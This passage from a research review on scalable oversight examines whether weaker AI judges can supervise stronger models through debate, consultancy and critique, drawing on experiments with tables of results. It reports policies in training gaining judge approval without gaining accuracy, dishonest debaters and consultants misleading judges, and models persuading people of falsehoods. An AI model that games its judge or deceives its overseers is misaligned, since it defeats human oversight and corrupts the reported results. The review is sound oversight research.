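A developer with an answer key can detect all of these failures. Without one, the developer mostly sees how often the judge approves, and a judge that misses more errors approves more often. Suppose a policy stays at 90% accuracy while its errors become harder to see, and the judge's true negative rate drops from 60% to 17%. If the judge still accepts 95% of right answers, the reported score rises from 89.5% to 93.8% even though the policy is no more accurate.

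Judging can fail in a similar way during training. In one of Wang's experiments, the share of answers to held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, but the policy's most likely answer to each problem showed no detectable gain in accuracy. Wang could see this only because the problems had known answers. *Checking the Checkers* warns that tests on a fixed set of outputs may understate how often a policy in training produces errors that its judge accepts, but says nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

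In research, there may be no answer key. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a procedure for economic theory in which one AI model proposes results and another attacks them. It warns that a proof that survives the attack may still be wrong, and that an error shared by both models "would pass through this protocol undetected".

Ballon and colleagues found that two judges of olympiad maths disagreed more on harder problems, and they describe an "emerging evaluator gap". They recommend an "evaluator margin", meaning that the judge should be clearly more capable than the model it judges. Where that isn't possible, as when judging the best model in the world, they recommend using several judges. But several judges may not add much. Han cites a study in which nine leading models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

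The remaining option is to have people label a sample of each new policy's answers and check the judge against those labels. Fiedler recommends this, and it guards against relying on error rates measured on an older model. But Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to human judges too, so if a majority vote of crowdworkers is less accurate than the policy, the crowdworkers' labels are of little use compared with ground truth.

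## The case that a weak judge can manage with help from strong models

Some researchers accept that a judge weaker than the policy will miss many of the policy's errors, and conclude that the judge shouldn't work alone. A model as strong as the policy can look for errors and explain them, and the judge then only has to decide whether the explanation is correct. That may take much less ability than assessing the answer unaided.

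A model strong enough to find errors may also be strong enough to invent or hide them. The usual solution is to have strong models argue against each other, so that each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

### Debate, consultancy and critique

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
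2. They take turns making short statements, and each can respond to what the other has written.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. One model's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by letting a false statement pass.

Irving and colleagues intended the judge to be human, but a weaker model can judge instead. The two debaters can be copies of one model, which makes them equally strong.

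In consultancy, a model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge decides whether to believe it. In some experiments, the researchers assign the consultant an answer, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where one model presents its work and nobody argues back.

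A single critique takes less compute than a debate. The policy produces an answer, a second model (the critic) writes an assessment of whether the answer is right and why, and the judge reads both before deciding.

Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears an argument for only one side. A judge can do worse after hearing such an argument than after hearing none, so to show that debate helps, researchers also need to compare it with the same judge working unaided.

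### Why a lie should be easier to refute than to defend

Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge can't count that far. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. The judge can check that her two numbers add up to 78,500, and since that total is wrong, at least one of them must be wrong too. The other debater, Bob, points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half the same way. After about 20 splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

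The judge follows only one path through a huge tree of possible disputes, and relies on Bob to choose a path that leads to the error. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by a champion program is good, but if two copies of the program play the game out, the novice can count the score.

In theory, debate lets a limited judge decide much harder problems. A judge that can only do quick computations can check answers to problems in NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if its computing power is limited.

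Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity theory an analogy, because real debaters aren't perfect and real judges make mistakes even on simple steps. They worry in particular that people will reject a true statement because it conflicts with what they already believe. They expect that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do, but say that only experiments can show whether a given judge is above it.

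"AI safety via debate" tested the idea with a small image classifier as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. The dishonest debater had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. Without that rule, the honest debater won on only 74.4%.

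### When the debaters know something the judge doesn't

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate between language models on questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters and was also the best AI judge, so that judge was weaker than the debaters only because it lacked the story.

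| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed more than half the gap. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and using the one most likely to convince a judge. This made the judge more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. This is encouraging for debate because training also rewards models for winning the judge's approval.

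However, the debaters' arguments may have contributed little. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quote as genuine or not. AI judges that saw only the quotes did better than those that also saw the arguments, because arguments gave the dishonest side more ways to mislead. Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, since a debater could otherwise invent a different story.

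In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether debate also helps when the judge has all the information but reasons less well. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each: three reading tasks in which the judge couldn't see the article, five text tasks covering maths, coding, logic, science and general knowledge, and one task with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

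Debate beat consultancy throughout, but its advantage over the unaided judge depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Reading tasks, article hidden from the judge | Other text tasks, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better than unaided | Worse than unaided |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

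Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. The image task, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, also showed no clear difference (p = 0.11). On the reading tasks, every judge did best when it simply read the article.

Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so they also tested cases in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it chose. Judges found the consultant about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, judges caught many more wrong answers but also accepted fewer right ones, so they were no more accurate overall.

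Kenton and colleagues also read 12 logic debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest judge, had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error of its own, often even though the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

Current models are far stronger than those in either study, so the results are weak evidence about what judges can do today. But the results do show why a test of debate has to separate giving the judge facts it lacks from helping it reason about facts it already has.

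### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the second kind of help with newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The policy answers a problem, and a critic, another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. In a full debate, the two then exchange rebuttals before the judge decides whether the answer is right. The problems were logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids, and code problems from programming competitions. In June 2026 the same researchers rewrote their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* and added very hard maths problems.

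The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and, like balanced agreement, gives equal weight to a judge's performance on right answers and on wrong answers. The percentages are solve rates, which the researchers reported for logic and code.

| Task | Policy and critic | Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
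| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
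| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic rows, the first code row and the first two maths rows. But for gpt-oss on maths, this was only because consultancy made the judge worse. With debate, the judge scored 0.746, about the same as when it saw only the answer. A critique raised the score by 0.07 to 0.19 over the answer alone in four rows and made little difference in the other four.

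The rebuttals added almost nothing. In seven rows the full debate was within 0.02 of a single critique, and in the remaining row it was 0.05 worse. So the results support critique more than the kind of debate Irving and colleagues imagined, in which the exchange continues until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Rebuttals may matter more in training, since Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that extra rounds helped when they deliberately weakened the judge.

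The critique reduced opposite errors in two judges. Qwen3.5-35B tended to accept wrong code, and with a critique it accepted 35 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Opus 4.5 often rejected right answers to puzzles it couldn't solve, and with a critique it accepted 33 points more of the right answers. Opus 4.5's improvement partly answers the knowledge argument, which predicts that a judge will reject right answers it can't find itself.

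Part of debate's advantage on code came from a poor prompt. The judge's original instructions were to be sceptical of the policy's defence of its answer, which led Qwen3.5-35B to reject correct answers. With a simpler prompt, its consultancy score rose and debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 7.3. The advantage doesn't seem to come from the extra text, since on code a second consultant made no clear difference for Qwen3.5-35B and made Qwen3-4B worse.

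One of Michael's two objections in the comments on the post was that a judge can score higher on macro-F1 merely because it accepts and rejects in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results and found that balanced agreement also rose, by 13 to 14 points in the logic rows and the first code row, and by about 6 points in the first two maths rows.

The other objection was that this isn't really adversarial debate. The critic is free to agree with the policy, and neither model has to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. Elasky and colleagues concede this and plan to test both kinds of debate with training. The experiment therefore shows that an honest second opinion can help a weaker judge, but not whether the judge could cope with a critic trying to mislead it.

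### Checking the critic or believing it

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critique helped only when two conditions held. The critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was with the answer alone, and the judge had to check the critic's claims rather than trust them. In the original experiments on logic and code, three pairs of models met both conditions and the other two met neither. With only five pairs, and none that met just one condition, we can't tell how much each condition matters.

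The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairs where the critique helped, the judge did so at least 97% of the time when it saw a single critique. In the other two pairs, judges did so less often when given a critique. The rate fell from 67% with the answer alone to 16% for gpt-oss-20B, and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B. These judges mostly summarized the critique.

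But even a judge that works through the problem may do little independent checking. On code, Qwen3.5-35B had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect the judge was mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it.

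In all three pairs where critique helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. A program that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well as the judge. Developers who can trust the critic can use its verdicts directly. They need the judge for cases where the critic is mistaken or dishonest, and in those cases Qwen3.5-35B did no better than chance.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with human judges. They told people that a model was right most of the time but not always, and tested whether simple aids helped them notice its errors. In one study, 192 people answered four questions each on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, after talking to a model that was right on three of the four. They got 71% right, but would have got 75% by accepting every answer the model originally gave. Half of them had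 first read arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not clearly improve their accuracy overall.

In a second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Half of the people also received the model's suggestions about what to check. Those who received suggestions got 73% right, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

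Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the results of an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. They think people may have done this partly by answering the questions they knew the answers to and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can answer every question the person can.

These studies used people, old models and very simple aids, so they don't show that debate between current models fails. But they set a useful standard, that a judge with help should do better than one that simply believes the stronger model. Elasky and colleagues' judges did better than they would have by always accepting the policy's answer, but not clearly better than by always accepting the critic's.

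Another study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), casts doubt on the idea that lies are harder to defend. It reports that when people were unsure of an answer, AI models could persuade them of a falsehood as easily as of the truth. Falsehoods were at a disadvantage only when people were already confident of the truth. There was no opposing model to point out the lies, so this is stronger evidence against consultancy than against debate. But it suggests that the truth may have no advantage of its own when the judge knows little.

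### How far help can extend a judge's reach

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to benefit from help, and that this minimum differs between tasks. The judges that gained nothing on code, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check an argument. The older studies fit this pattern. Debate didn't help Gemma 7B even on the reading tasks, and in Khan and colleagues' experiments GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds.

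A judge's solve rate doesn't show whether it is above the floor. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one in eight of the logic puzzles and gained a great deal from a critique, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the code problems and gained nothing. One reason may be that a critic can point to a specific square in a puzzle that breaks the rule, which is easy to check, whereas checking a claim about a program can mean tracing it through many steps. (For gpt-oss-20B there was also little to gain, because its critic was no better than the judge at telling right code from wrong.)

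The critic's ability also seems to limit how well a judge can do with a debate. Elasky and colleagues repeated the code experiment with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, so that the judge was as strong as the policy and the critic. When it saw only the answer, it scored 0.801, compared with 0.661 for the smaller judge. But with a full debate, the two judges scored almost the same, 0.837 and 0.833.

The ceiling could be especially low for errors that the policy and the critic both overlook. In every pair, the policy, critic and judge came from the same family of models. A commenter on the post pointed out that the three models may therefore miss the same errors, and Elasky and colleagues think this is likely. A critic from another family might find different errors, but they hadn't tested one when they replied to the comment.

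Help lets a judge supervise stronger models, but only up to a point, because the judge must be able to check the critic's argument and the critic must be able to find the error. In the example of counting primes, checking the argument never gets harder. Going from a million to a billion adds only about ten splits, and the last step is still to check one number. If most disputes broke down like this, a judge of fixed ability could supervise much stronger models.

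Irving and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they all do. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence taken together, and some arguments depend on concepts the judge doesn't understand. If stronger policies rely more on such arguments, the floor will rise, and a judge that could once use a critique will no longer be able to. Elasky and colleagues also cite work by Engels and colleagues in which every procedure tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

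Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers check that a critic outperforms the judge, and that the judge verifies the critic's claims, before relying on the critic. The first check requires answers whose correct verdicts are already known, which developers often lack for open-ended work.

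## Whether a judge can assess answers to questions it cannot solve

Optimists think checking an answer is easier than finding one, so they expect a judge to tell right answers from wrong ones even on questions it can't solve. Pessimists think the judge has to work out the answer before it can check one, and expect its verdicts on those questions to be little better than guesses. The disagreement matters more as the capability gap grows, because a stronger policy answers more of the questions its judge fails.

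### How to test it

The obvious test is to have the judge answer every question itself, then compare how accurately it grades the policy's answers on the questions it solved and on those it failed. This comparison can go wrong in several ways.

Questions the judge fails are usually hard for the policy too, so the policy's answers to them are more often wrong than its answers to questions the judge solved. Suppose the policy is right on 80% of the questions the judge solved and 20% of those it failed. A judge could accept every answer in the first group and reject every answer in the second, without checking any of them, and reach 80% agreement in both. Measured by agreement alone, failing a question would seem to make no difference. The problem is visible in the true positive and true negative rates, because this judge accepts none of the right answers to the questions it failed.

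Hard questions may also produce longer answers and subtler mistakes, which would lower the judge's accuracy even if it knew the solution. And sorting questions by whether the judge solves them in one attempt is noisy. A question it solves half the time could fall into either group, and on a four-option exam it will correctly guess about a quarter of the answers it doesn't know. These sorting errors make the groups more alike and hide part of any real difference between them.

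### GPT-4 Turbo on competition maths and logic puzzles

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether a model that struggles with a question also struggles to judge answers to it. GPT-4 Turbo judged its own answers and those of Claude 3 Opus without a reference answer. The questions came from three school maths competitions (AMC12, AIME and SMC) and from Zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out which person has which hobby, food or nationality.

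The last column below is calculated from the solve rates. It shows the error rate of a judge that gives every answer the same verdict, using whichever verdict produces fewer errors for that row.

| Task | Model judged | Its solve rate | Judge's error rate | Error rate of a constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC12 | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 38.0% | 46% |
| AMC12 | Claude 3 Opus | 56% | 38.8% | 44% |
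| AIME | GPT-4 Turbo | 13.8% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| AIME | Claude 3 Opus | 6.9% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| SMC | GPT-4 Turbo | 70.6% | 35.3% | 29.4% |
| SMC | Claude 3 Opus | 58.8% | 29.4% | 41.2% |
| Zebra puzzles | GPT-4 Turbo | 38% | 42% | 38% |
| Zebra puzzles | Claude 3 Opus | 34% | 46% | 34% |

In five of the table's eight rows, giving every answer the same verdict would have led to fewer errors than the judge made. Error rates can also be misleading. GPT-4 Turbo had its lowest error rates on AIME, the competition it was worst at, because nearly all the answers there were wrong and it rejected most of them.

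These figures compare tasks, not questions the judge solved with questions it failed. But when GPT-4 Turbo judged its own answers, every wrong answer was to a question it had failed. White and colleagues also reported the scores the judge awarded, from which the counts can be calculated. Over the four tasks, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 48 of its 62 right answers and rejected 45 (54%) of its 83 wrong ones.

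This is a harsh test, since a model that has made a mistake may well repeat it when checking. The test also can't show whether GPT-4 Turbo would recognize a right answer to a question it had failed, because none of its own answers to those questions were right. White and colleagues call the study preliminary and say that a prompt written for these tasks might do better. They also expect exceptions for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and for judges that can see the correct answer.

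### Sorting questions by whether the judge solved them

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can judge answers to questions they cannot solve. The researchers took 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and worked with experts to write 160 more about business and finance. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees then marked each answer against an expert's solution, and the researchers dropped the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models also served as judges, and each judge's verdict was the majority of five attempts.

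The judges scored answers individually and also compared pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. They worked with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with an expert's answer as the reference.

Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

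A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. A judge that rejects everything gets 0, so kappa removes the reward for doing that.

| Judge | Method | Solved, no reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, own reference | Failed, expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Absolute | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | Pairwise | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Absolute | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
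| Llama 3.3 70B | Pairwise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Absolute | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Phi 4 | Pairwise | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Absolute | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Pairwise | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Absolute | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Pairwise | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the analysts on the questions it had failed. The difference is large for every judge except Yi, which did poorly on both groups and whose difference is within the margin of error. If the right answer came first in half the pairs, GPT-4o's pairwise kappas correspond to choosing correctly 89% of the time on questions it had solved and 65% on questions it had failed. Phi 4 fell from about 84% to 46%, which is no better than guessing. Llama still chose correctly about 70% of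 the time on questions it had failed, which is better than chance.

Kappa tends to fall when one verdict is rare, which could explain part of the drop in absolute scoring. A judge that accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.60 if half the answers are right, but only 0.35 if a tenth are. Pairwise judging avoids this problem because every pair has one right answer, but most of the judges dropped at least as far in pairwise judging.

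The expert's reference also helps to show whether the judge grades poorly because it doesn't know the answer or because the material is hard to grade. On the questions GPT-4o had failed, its agreement with the analysts in absolute scoring rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.81 when it could see the reference, although the questions and answers were the same. If those answers had been too long or confusing to grade, the reference shouldn't have helped so much. However, the analysts had used the same reference, so a mistake in it would have misled both them and the judge, and the two would still have agreed.

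The judges in this study are from 2024. Current models would solve many more of the 200 questions, but the study doesn't measure how well they would judge answers to the ones they still fail.

### What a reference answer changes

A judge can write its own reference answer by solving the question first. Zheng and colleagues found that this sharply reduced GPT-4's grading mistakes on elementary maths problems it could already solve. In the new study, too, a judge's own reference improved every pairwise result on questions the judge had solved but none on questions it had failed, as one would expect if the benefit comes from the reference being correct.

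Reference answers written by a model can be wrong even in a widely used benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 that GPT-4 had written for their MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3, explaining that the three corners lay on a line.

In a further test, judges given a wrong reference answer rejected many right answers, though they also accepted few wrong ones. An unrelated reference did not have this effect, presumably because the judge can see that it is useless. So a plausible reference with a mistake in it can be worse than none. In a few cases a judge noticed that the reference was wrong, overruled it and graded the answer correctly. But when a judge accepted an answer that contradicted the wrong reference, it had usually just reasoned badly, for example by claiming that the two agreed.

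GPT-4o's reference answers, once people had confirmed that they were correct, worked about as well as the experts'. This saves time, since checking a solution is usually faster than writing one. Krumdick and colleagues also warn that a judge using its own answers as references favours its own outputs more.

A small judge with a good reference can do better than a large judge without a good one. Qwen 2.5 7B with the experts' references agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with references written by a model. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) similarly reports that models that had failed a free-form question could still judge answers to it accurately when they had the reference.

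*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports balanced agreement on 500 pairs. Agreement was 64.5% when the judge had neither the reference answer nor the background knowledge needed to check the answer, 85.2% with the knowledge, and 91.9% with the reference. Some of the reference's advantage arose because the correct answers in this test repeated the reference, so the judge could recognize them by comparing the wording.

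A reference can make a judge less accurate when many answers are acceptable. In a test on 310 summaries, the same paper found that a judge given only a reference summary tended to flag correct sentences as errors more often. The increase was not statistically significant under one scoring method (p = 0.133) and was just significant under another (p = 0.047), so the evidence is weak. The effect is plausible, though, because a true sentence can be missing from the reference. References are therefore less useful for the writing and research tasks that most need judges. When a question has exactly one right answer in a fixed format, a program can usually compare an answer with the reference more reliably than a judge can.

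### Harder problems and stronger policies

*Variation in Verification* measures how hard each problem is for models in general, using the average solve rate of 15 models with 64 attempts each, rather than whether a particular judge solved it. The problems include 2,347 in maths, 1,196 college-level exam questions and 901 questions on logic and science. Each judge marked eight answers per problem from each model, four right and four wrong where possible, without seeing a reference answer. The paper scores judges by balanced agreement, so a judge that rejected everything would get 50%.

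Difficulty and the policy's strength affected different kinds of error:

| Change | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Problems get easier | Rises steadily | No clear trend |
| Policy gets stronger | Rises slightly | Falls sharply |

On hard problems, then, judges do the most harm by rejecting right answers, as the knowledge argument predicts. But they also miss many wrong answers in maths. A judge that always compared answers with its own solution would catch nearly all of these, because two models seldom make exactly the same mistake.

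The paper also tested two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Like the other judges, they accepted more right answers on easier problems and missed more of the errors made by stronger policies. But unlike the others, they also rejected more of the wrong answers on easier problems. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help a judge find errors mainly on problems it can solve.

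A judge's own solve rate mattered more on medium problems than on hard ones. On medium problems, which the models solved 40–50% of the time on average, balanced agreement rose almost linearly with the judge's solve rate (correlation above 0.9). On hard problems, with an average solve rate of 10–30%, better solvers were hardly better judges. In maths, balanced agreement levelled off at around 65%.

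One comparison suggests that the stronger judges did not make full use of their ability to solve problems. On maths problems with an average solve rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both reached a balanced agreement of about 70%. A judge that solved each problem itself and accepted only answers matching its own would accept correct answers about as often as it could solve the problems, and would reject nearly all wrong answers. Its balanced agreement would then be about 70% for Qwen2.5-72B, as observed, but about 80% for Qwen3-32B. Seeing the policy's solution may have led the stronger judge to abandon a correct answer, as happened to GPT-4 in the small test by Zheng and colleagues.

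Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to assess answers to it well, either. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest maths problems, but their balanced agreement as judges differed by about ten points.

On hard questions in logic and science, judges did worse than chance. *Variation in Verification* attributes this to the small number of answer options. Suppose a question can be answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", the right answer is "yes", and the judge believes it is "no". The judge rejects every policy that answers "yes", so its true positive rate is 0%. It accepts the wrong answer "no" and rejects the wrong answer "uncertain", so if policies give these two equally often, its true negative rate is 50%. Balanced agreement, the average of the two rates, is then 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

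A judge that only compares answers with its own rejects every correct answer to the questions it gets wrong. With k options, its true negative rate on those questions is (k − 2)/(k − 1), and its balanced agreement is half of that, which is 44% for ten options and almost 50% for open-ended maths. This is always below the 50% expected from random guessing, so a judge that scores above 50% on such questions must be checking answers in some other way.

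### Ways to check an answer without solving the question

A judge that cannot solve a question may still be able to reject an answer because it contradicts itself or contains an elementary mistake. The evidence supports this for weak policies. In *Variation in Verification*, GPT-4.1-mini screened almost 99,000 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors and missing conclusions, and found them less often as the policy got stronger. Finding no contradictions is also a poor reason to accept an answer, because an answer can be consistent and wrong.

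A judge can check some answers by substitution. To check the solution of an equation, it puts the number into the equation. To check an answer to 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks for a set of true-or-false values satisfying every condition on a list, it tests the values against each condition. This kind of check can justify accepting an answer as well as rejecting it.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) covered nine tasks, including 3-SAT and Sudoku. It measured a judge's gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the policy's solve rate. If a policy is right 60% of the time and 80% of the answers the judge accepts are right, the gain is 20 points. Gains were consistently higher on a group of maths and logic tasks than on the rest, as expected if judges can check answers by substitution, though those tasks may also be easier to judge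 for other reasons. Judges with higher solve rates also tended to be more accurate overall. Lu and colleagues didn't separate out the questions each judge had failed, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from those questions.

The grid puzzles used by Elasky and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of them but judged the policy's answers with a macro-F1 of 0.719 without seeing a critique. If it had been right about every puzzle it could solve and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 0.56, so it must have correctly judged answers to many puzzles it couldn't solve. A likely reason is that a judge can test a proposed grid against the examples without having to find the rule from scratch.

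The drawback of substitution is that tasks which allow it often don't need an AI judge. For example, Lu and colleagues scored the policies' answers to Sudoku and 3-SAT problems with a program that applied the rules.

A judge could also check a solution line by line, since each step may be simple even if finding the whole argument was hard. Computer proof checkers work this way and don't need to be able to find proofs themselves. Language models have done much less well at checking ordinary written proofs. In *Hard2Verify*, weaker judges approved nearly every step. When a strong policy's only mistake is overlooking a case at the start, the judge has to notice that the case is missing.

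None of these methods helped GPT-4o or Phi 4 much on the finance and maths questions they had failed. Many of those questions depend on knowing a rule, such as how an accounting standard treats a short lease. An answer that applies the wrong rule can still be internally consistent, and the judge can't check it by substituting it back into the question.

Reasoning models might show a larger difference in judging accuracy between the questions they solve and the ones they fail. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. A model that checks its own attempts will often correct the mistakes it recognizes, so a larger share of the questions it still fails will be ones where it can't recognize a mistake. Such a model could be a better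 judge overall and still do badly at judging answers to the questions it fails.

### What would settle the question

A better experiment would have each judge attempt every question many times, so that one lucky guess doesn't count as solving it. The judge would also grade one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, both from the same stronger model. The researchers would report the true positive and true negative rates separately, so that a judge couldn't appear accurate by rejecting everything.

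To control for difficulty, the experiment would need two judges of similar overall ability that fail different questions. Both would grade the same answers to questions that only one of them solved, with each judge solving some that the other failed. If the judge that solved the question consistently graded more accurately, the difference would be hard to explain by the question being easy.

The researchers should also compare each judge with a simple procedure that solves the question and accepts only matching answers. If a judge does better than this procedure on questions it never solves, it is checking answers in some other way. Giving the judge only the policy's final answer, without the working, would show how much it relies on finding contradictions and checking individual steps. Running the experiment both on tasks where answers can be checked by substitution and on tasks where they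 can't would show how far success on puzzles carries over to questions of knowledge.

If the optimists are right, judges will stay well above chance on questions they never solve, even when the answers come from a much stronger policy and can't be checked by substitution. If the knowledge argument is right, their accuracy on these questions will fall to about 50% and recover when they see a correct reference answer. Today's best reasoning models would be the most informative judges to test, provided the questions are hard enough for them to fail and the right answers are known. Recent competition problems and machine-checked proofs can supply such questions in maths, but it is much harder to establish which answers are right in open-ended research.

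## Subtle errors and close contests between strong answers

Even a judge that can solve a problem may approve a wrong answer to it if the mistake is small. As policies improve, more of their wrong answers are fluent and correct except in one place. Pairwise judging also gets harder, because the judge more often has to choose between two good answers that differ in a single step.

### One wrong line

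Wang gives an example from an experiment in training a model against a judge. The model had to find the total number of pictures drawn by three people. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

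This judge had almost five times as many parameters as the policy, so it wasn't the weaker model, and it could presumably add three small numbers. But it had to answer yes or no without doing any working, and the solution was right except for the last sum.

A judge that goes by its general impression will tend to accept an answer with nine correct steps out of ten, even though one wrong step is enough to make the answer wrong. In a pairwise comparison, two solutions may be identical until the last line, so only that line can help the judge choose. If the solutions take different approaches, the judge has to find the one difference that matters among many that don't, such as the notation or the choice of method.

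### Telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones

*JudgeBench* tests judges on pairs like these. Its developers made the pairs in four steps:

1. They collected questions with known answers from college-level exams, logic puzzles, maths competitions and programming contests.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times.
3. An automatic checker marked every response, and GPT-4o-mini marked it again. The developers dropped responses on which the two disagreed, because these were usually correct answers in an unexpected format.
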